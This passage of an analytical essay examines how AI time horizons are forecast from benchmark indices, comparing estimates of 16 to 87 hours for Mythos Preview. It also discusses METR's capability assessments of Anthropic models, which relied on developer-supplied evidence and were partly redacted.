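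*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used this method before METR had published a horizon for Mythos Preview. Its index used developers' self-reported benchmark results. The line fitted the 14 models since OpenAI's o1 very well (R² = 0.977) and predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Predicting each of the 14 models from the others gave a median error of 9%.

The close fit comes largely from the long rise across many models and is weaker evidence about the top of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 3.2 points above GPT-5.3 Codex on this index, but its measured horizon was 12 hours, compared with 5.8. The fitted line predicts about 9 hours for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored another 9.6 points higher, where there was no data, so its predicted horizon again depended on the formula. Six formulas fitted to all 19 models with both an index score and a measured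 horizon gave predictions between 7.7 and 27 hours. Predictions from six individual benchmarks ranged from 5.4 to 18 hours, and Mythos Preview had beaten every earlier model on all six.

Another forecast that spring came to 87 hours. It started from the same 12-hour measurement for Opus 4.6 but used Anthropic's internal index, and it converted the gain in score into months of progress. Changing Donahue's calculation one step at a time shows where the difference comes from:

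| Step | Forecast for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Donahue's fitted line | 16 hours |
| Start from the measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of the line's 9 hours | 21 hours |
| Treat the gain in index score as six months of normal progress, with one doubling every three months | 49 hours |
| Treat it as 8.6 months of progress instead of six | 87 hours |

The six months in the third row is the gain of about 8 points, read off Anthropic's chart, divided by the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year. The 8.6 months is the two months between the models multiplied by 4.28, Anthropic's estimate of how many times faster its index had risen since Opus 4.6. That ratio depends heavily on where the faster trend begins. Anthropic also published a ratio of 1.86 for a trend starting at Opus 4.5, which would have led to a forecast of 28 hours.

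METR's later estimate of "at least 16 hours" is only weak evidence for Donahue and against the 87-hour forecast, because it lay at the edge of METR's suite.

Anyone who converts between a new model's index score and its time horizon assumes that the two are related as they were for earlier models. Changes in training can break this relation because they don't improve every skill equally. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, with a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused on these conditions in recent training. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make training easier.

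High index scores may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Once the benchmark results exist, a conversion takes almost no extra work, so it's a good way to decide which task lengths to build next. For Mythos Preview, forecasts from 8 to 87 hours could have shown that a suite with no tasks over 30 hours might not contain its 50% point, but they couldn't have supported a decision at a 40-hour threshold.

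### Observing the capability in use

Some safety thresholds concern a model's effects on the world, such as speeding up AI research, which a time horizon measures only indirectly. METR has increasingly relied on evidence from inside the developer. In June, its hardest tasks couldn't set an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's time horizon, but METR still judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

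For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its September assessment mainly on information from Anthropic. This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff who tracks AI research capabilities. METR also had 10 business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. It ran a few tasks of its own, including:

- Sunlight, in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report.
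- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning.

The speedrun is useful beyond the range of pass-or-fail tasks because a stronger model can keep improving its time. But the score doesn't measure how much human work an improvement represents, so someone still has to interpret it.

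Later that month, METR assessed Mythos 5.2 in a similar way. METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on a strong speedrun result, along with the questionnaire and interview. It was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

These assessments rely on the developer's information and METR's judgement instead of the fitted curve. Anthropic chose what to disclose and could review and edit METR's summaries, though METR wrote the first drafts and approved the final texts. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement. A developer could still give a misleading picture by leaving out information, and the few tasks that METR ran itself wouldn't necessarily reveal the omission.

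*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

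Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. Results from unreleased internal models make that argument hard to maintain. Inside access provided those results, which no outside evaluator could have obtained by fitting a better curve.

The public measure of the speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, so it has the weaknesses of any index near the top of its scale. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI, and Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible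 bottlenecks is also missing.

Under the agreement, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than removing material silently, because readers know the public argument is incomplete. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, and outsiders can't check METR's interpretation.

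Readers can at least check whether a doubling in the rate of AI progress is consistent with what staff report. Cotra treats AI progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share s of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve (1 + s) / s times as fast to double the overall rate. That is 3 times as fast for a share of one half and 2.5 times for two-thirds. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the benefit grows only with the square root of labour, so speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 3 takes 9 times as much effective labour.

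Cotra gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times with a somewhat wider range of assumptions, then raises it to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but the assumptions are loose enough to fit many answers, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

The interval of 1.3 to 3 is centred close to 2, the speed-up in Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, so even this level of access left it unclear whether the company had crossed the threshold. Under a cost rule with K = 10, though, anything near even odds that it had is enough to justify acting.

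Evidence from use also tends to arrive late. METR's comparison needed about a year of faster progress, during which Anthropic was already using the models that caused it. Such evidence can correct earlier estimates and show whether precautions should stay in place, but a developer that must decide on precautions before using a model still needs tasks that the model might fail.
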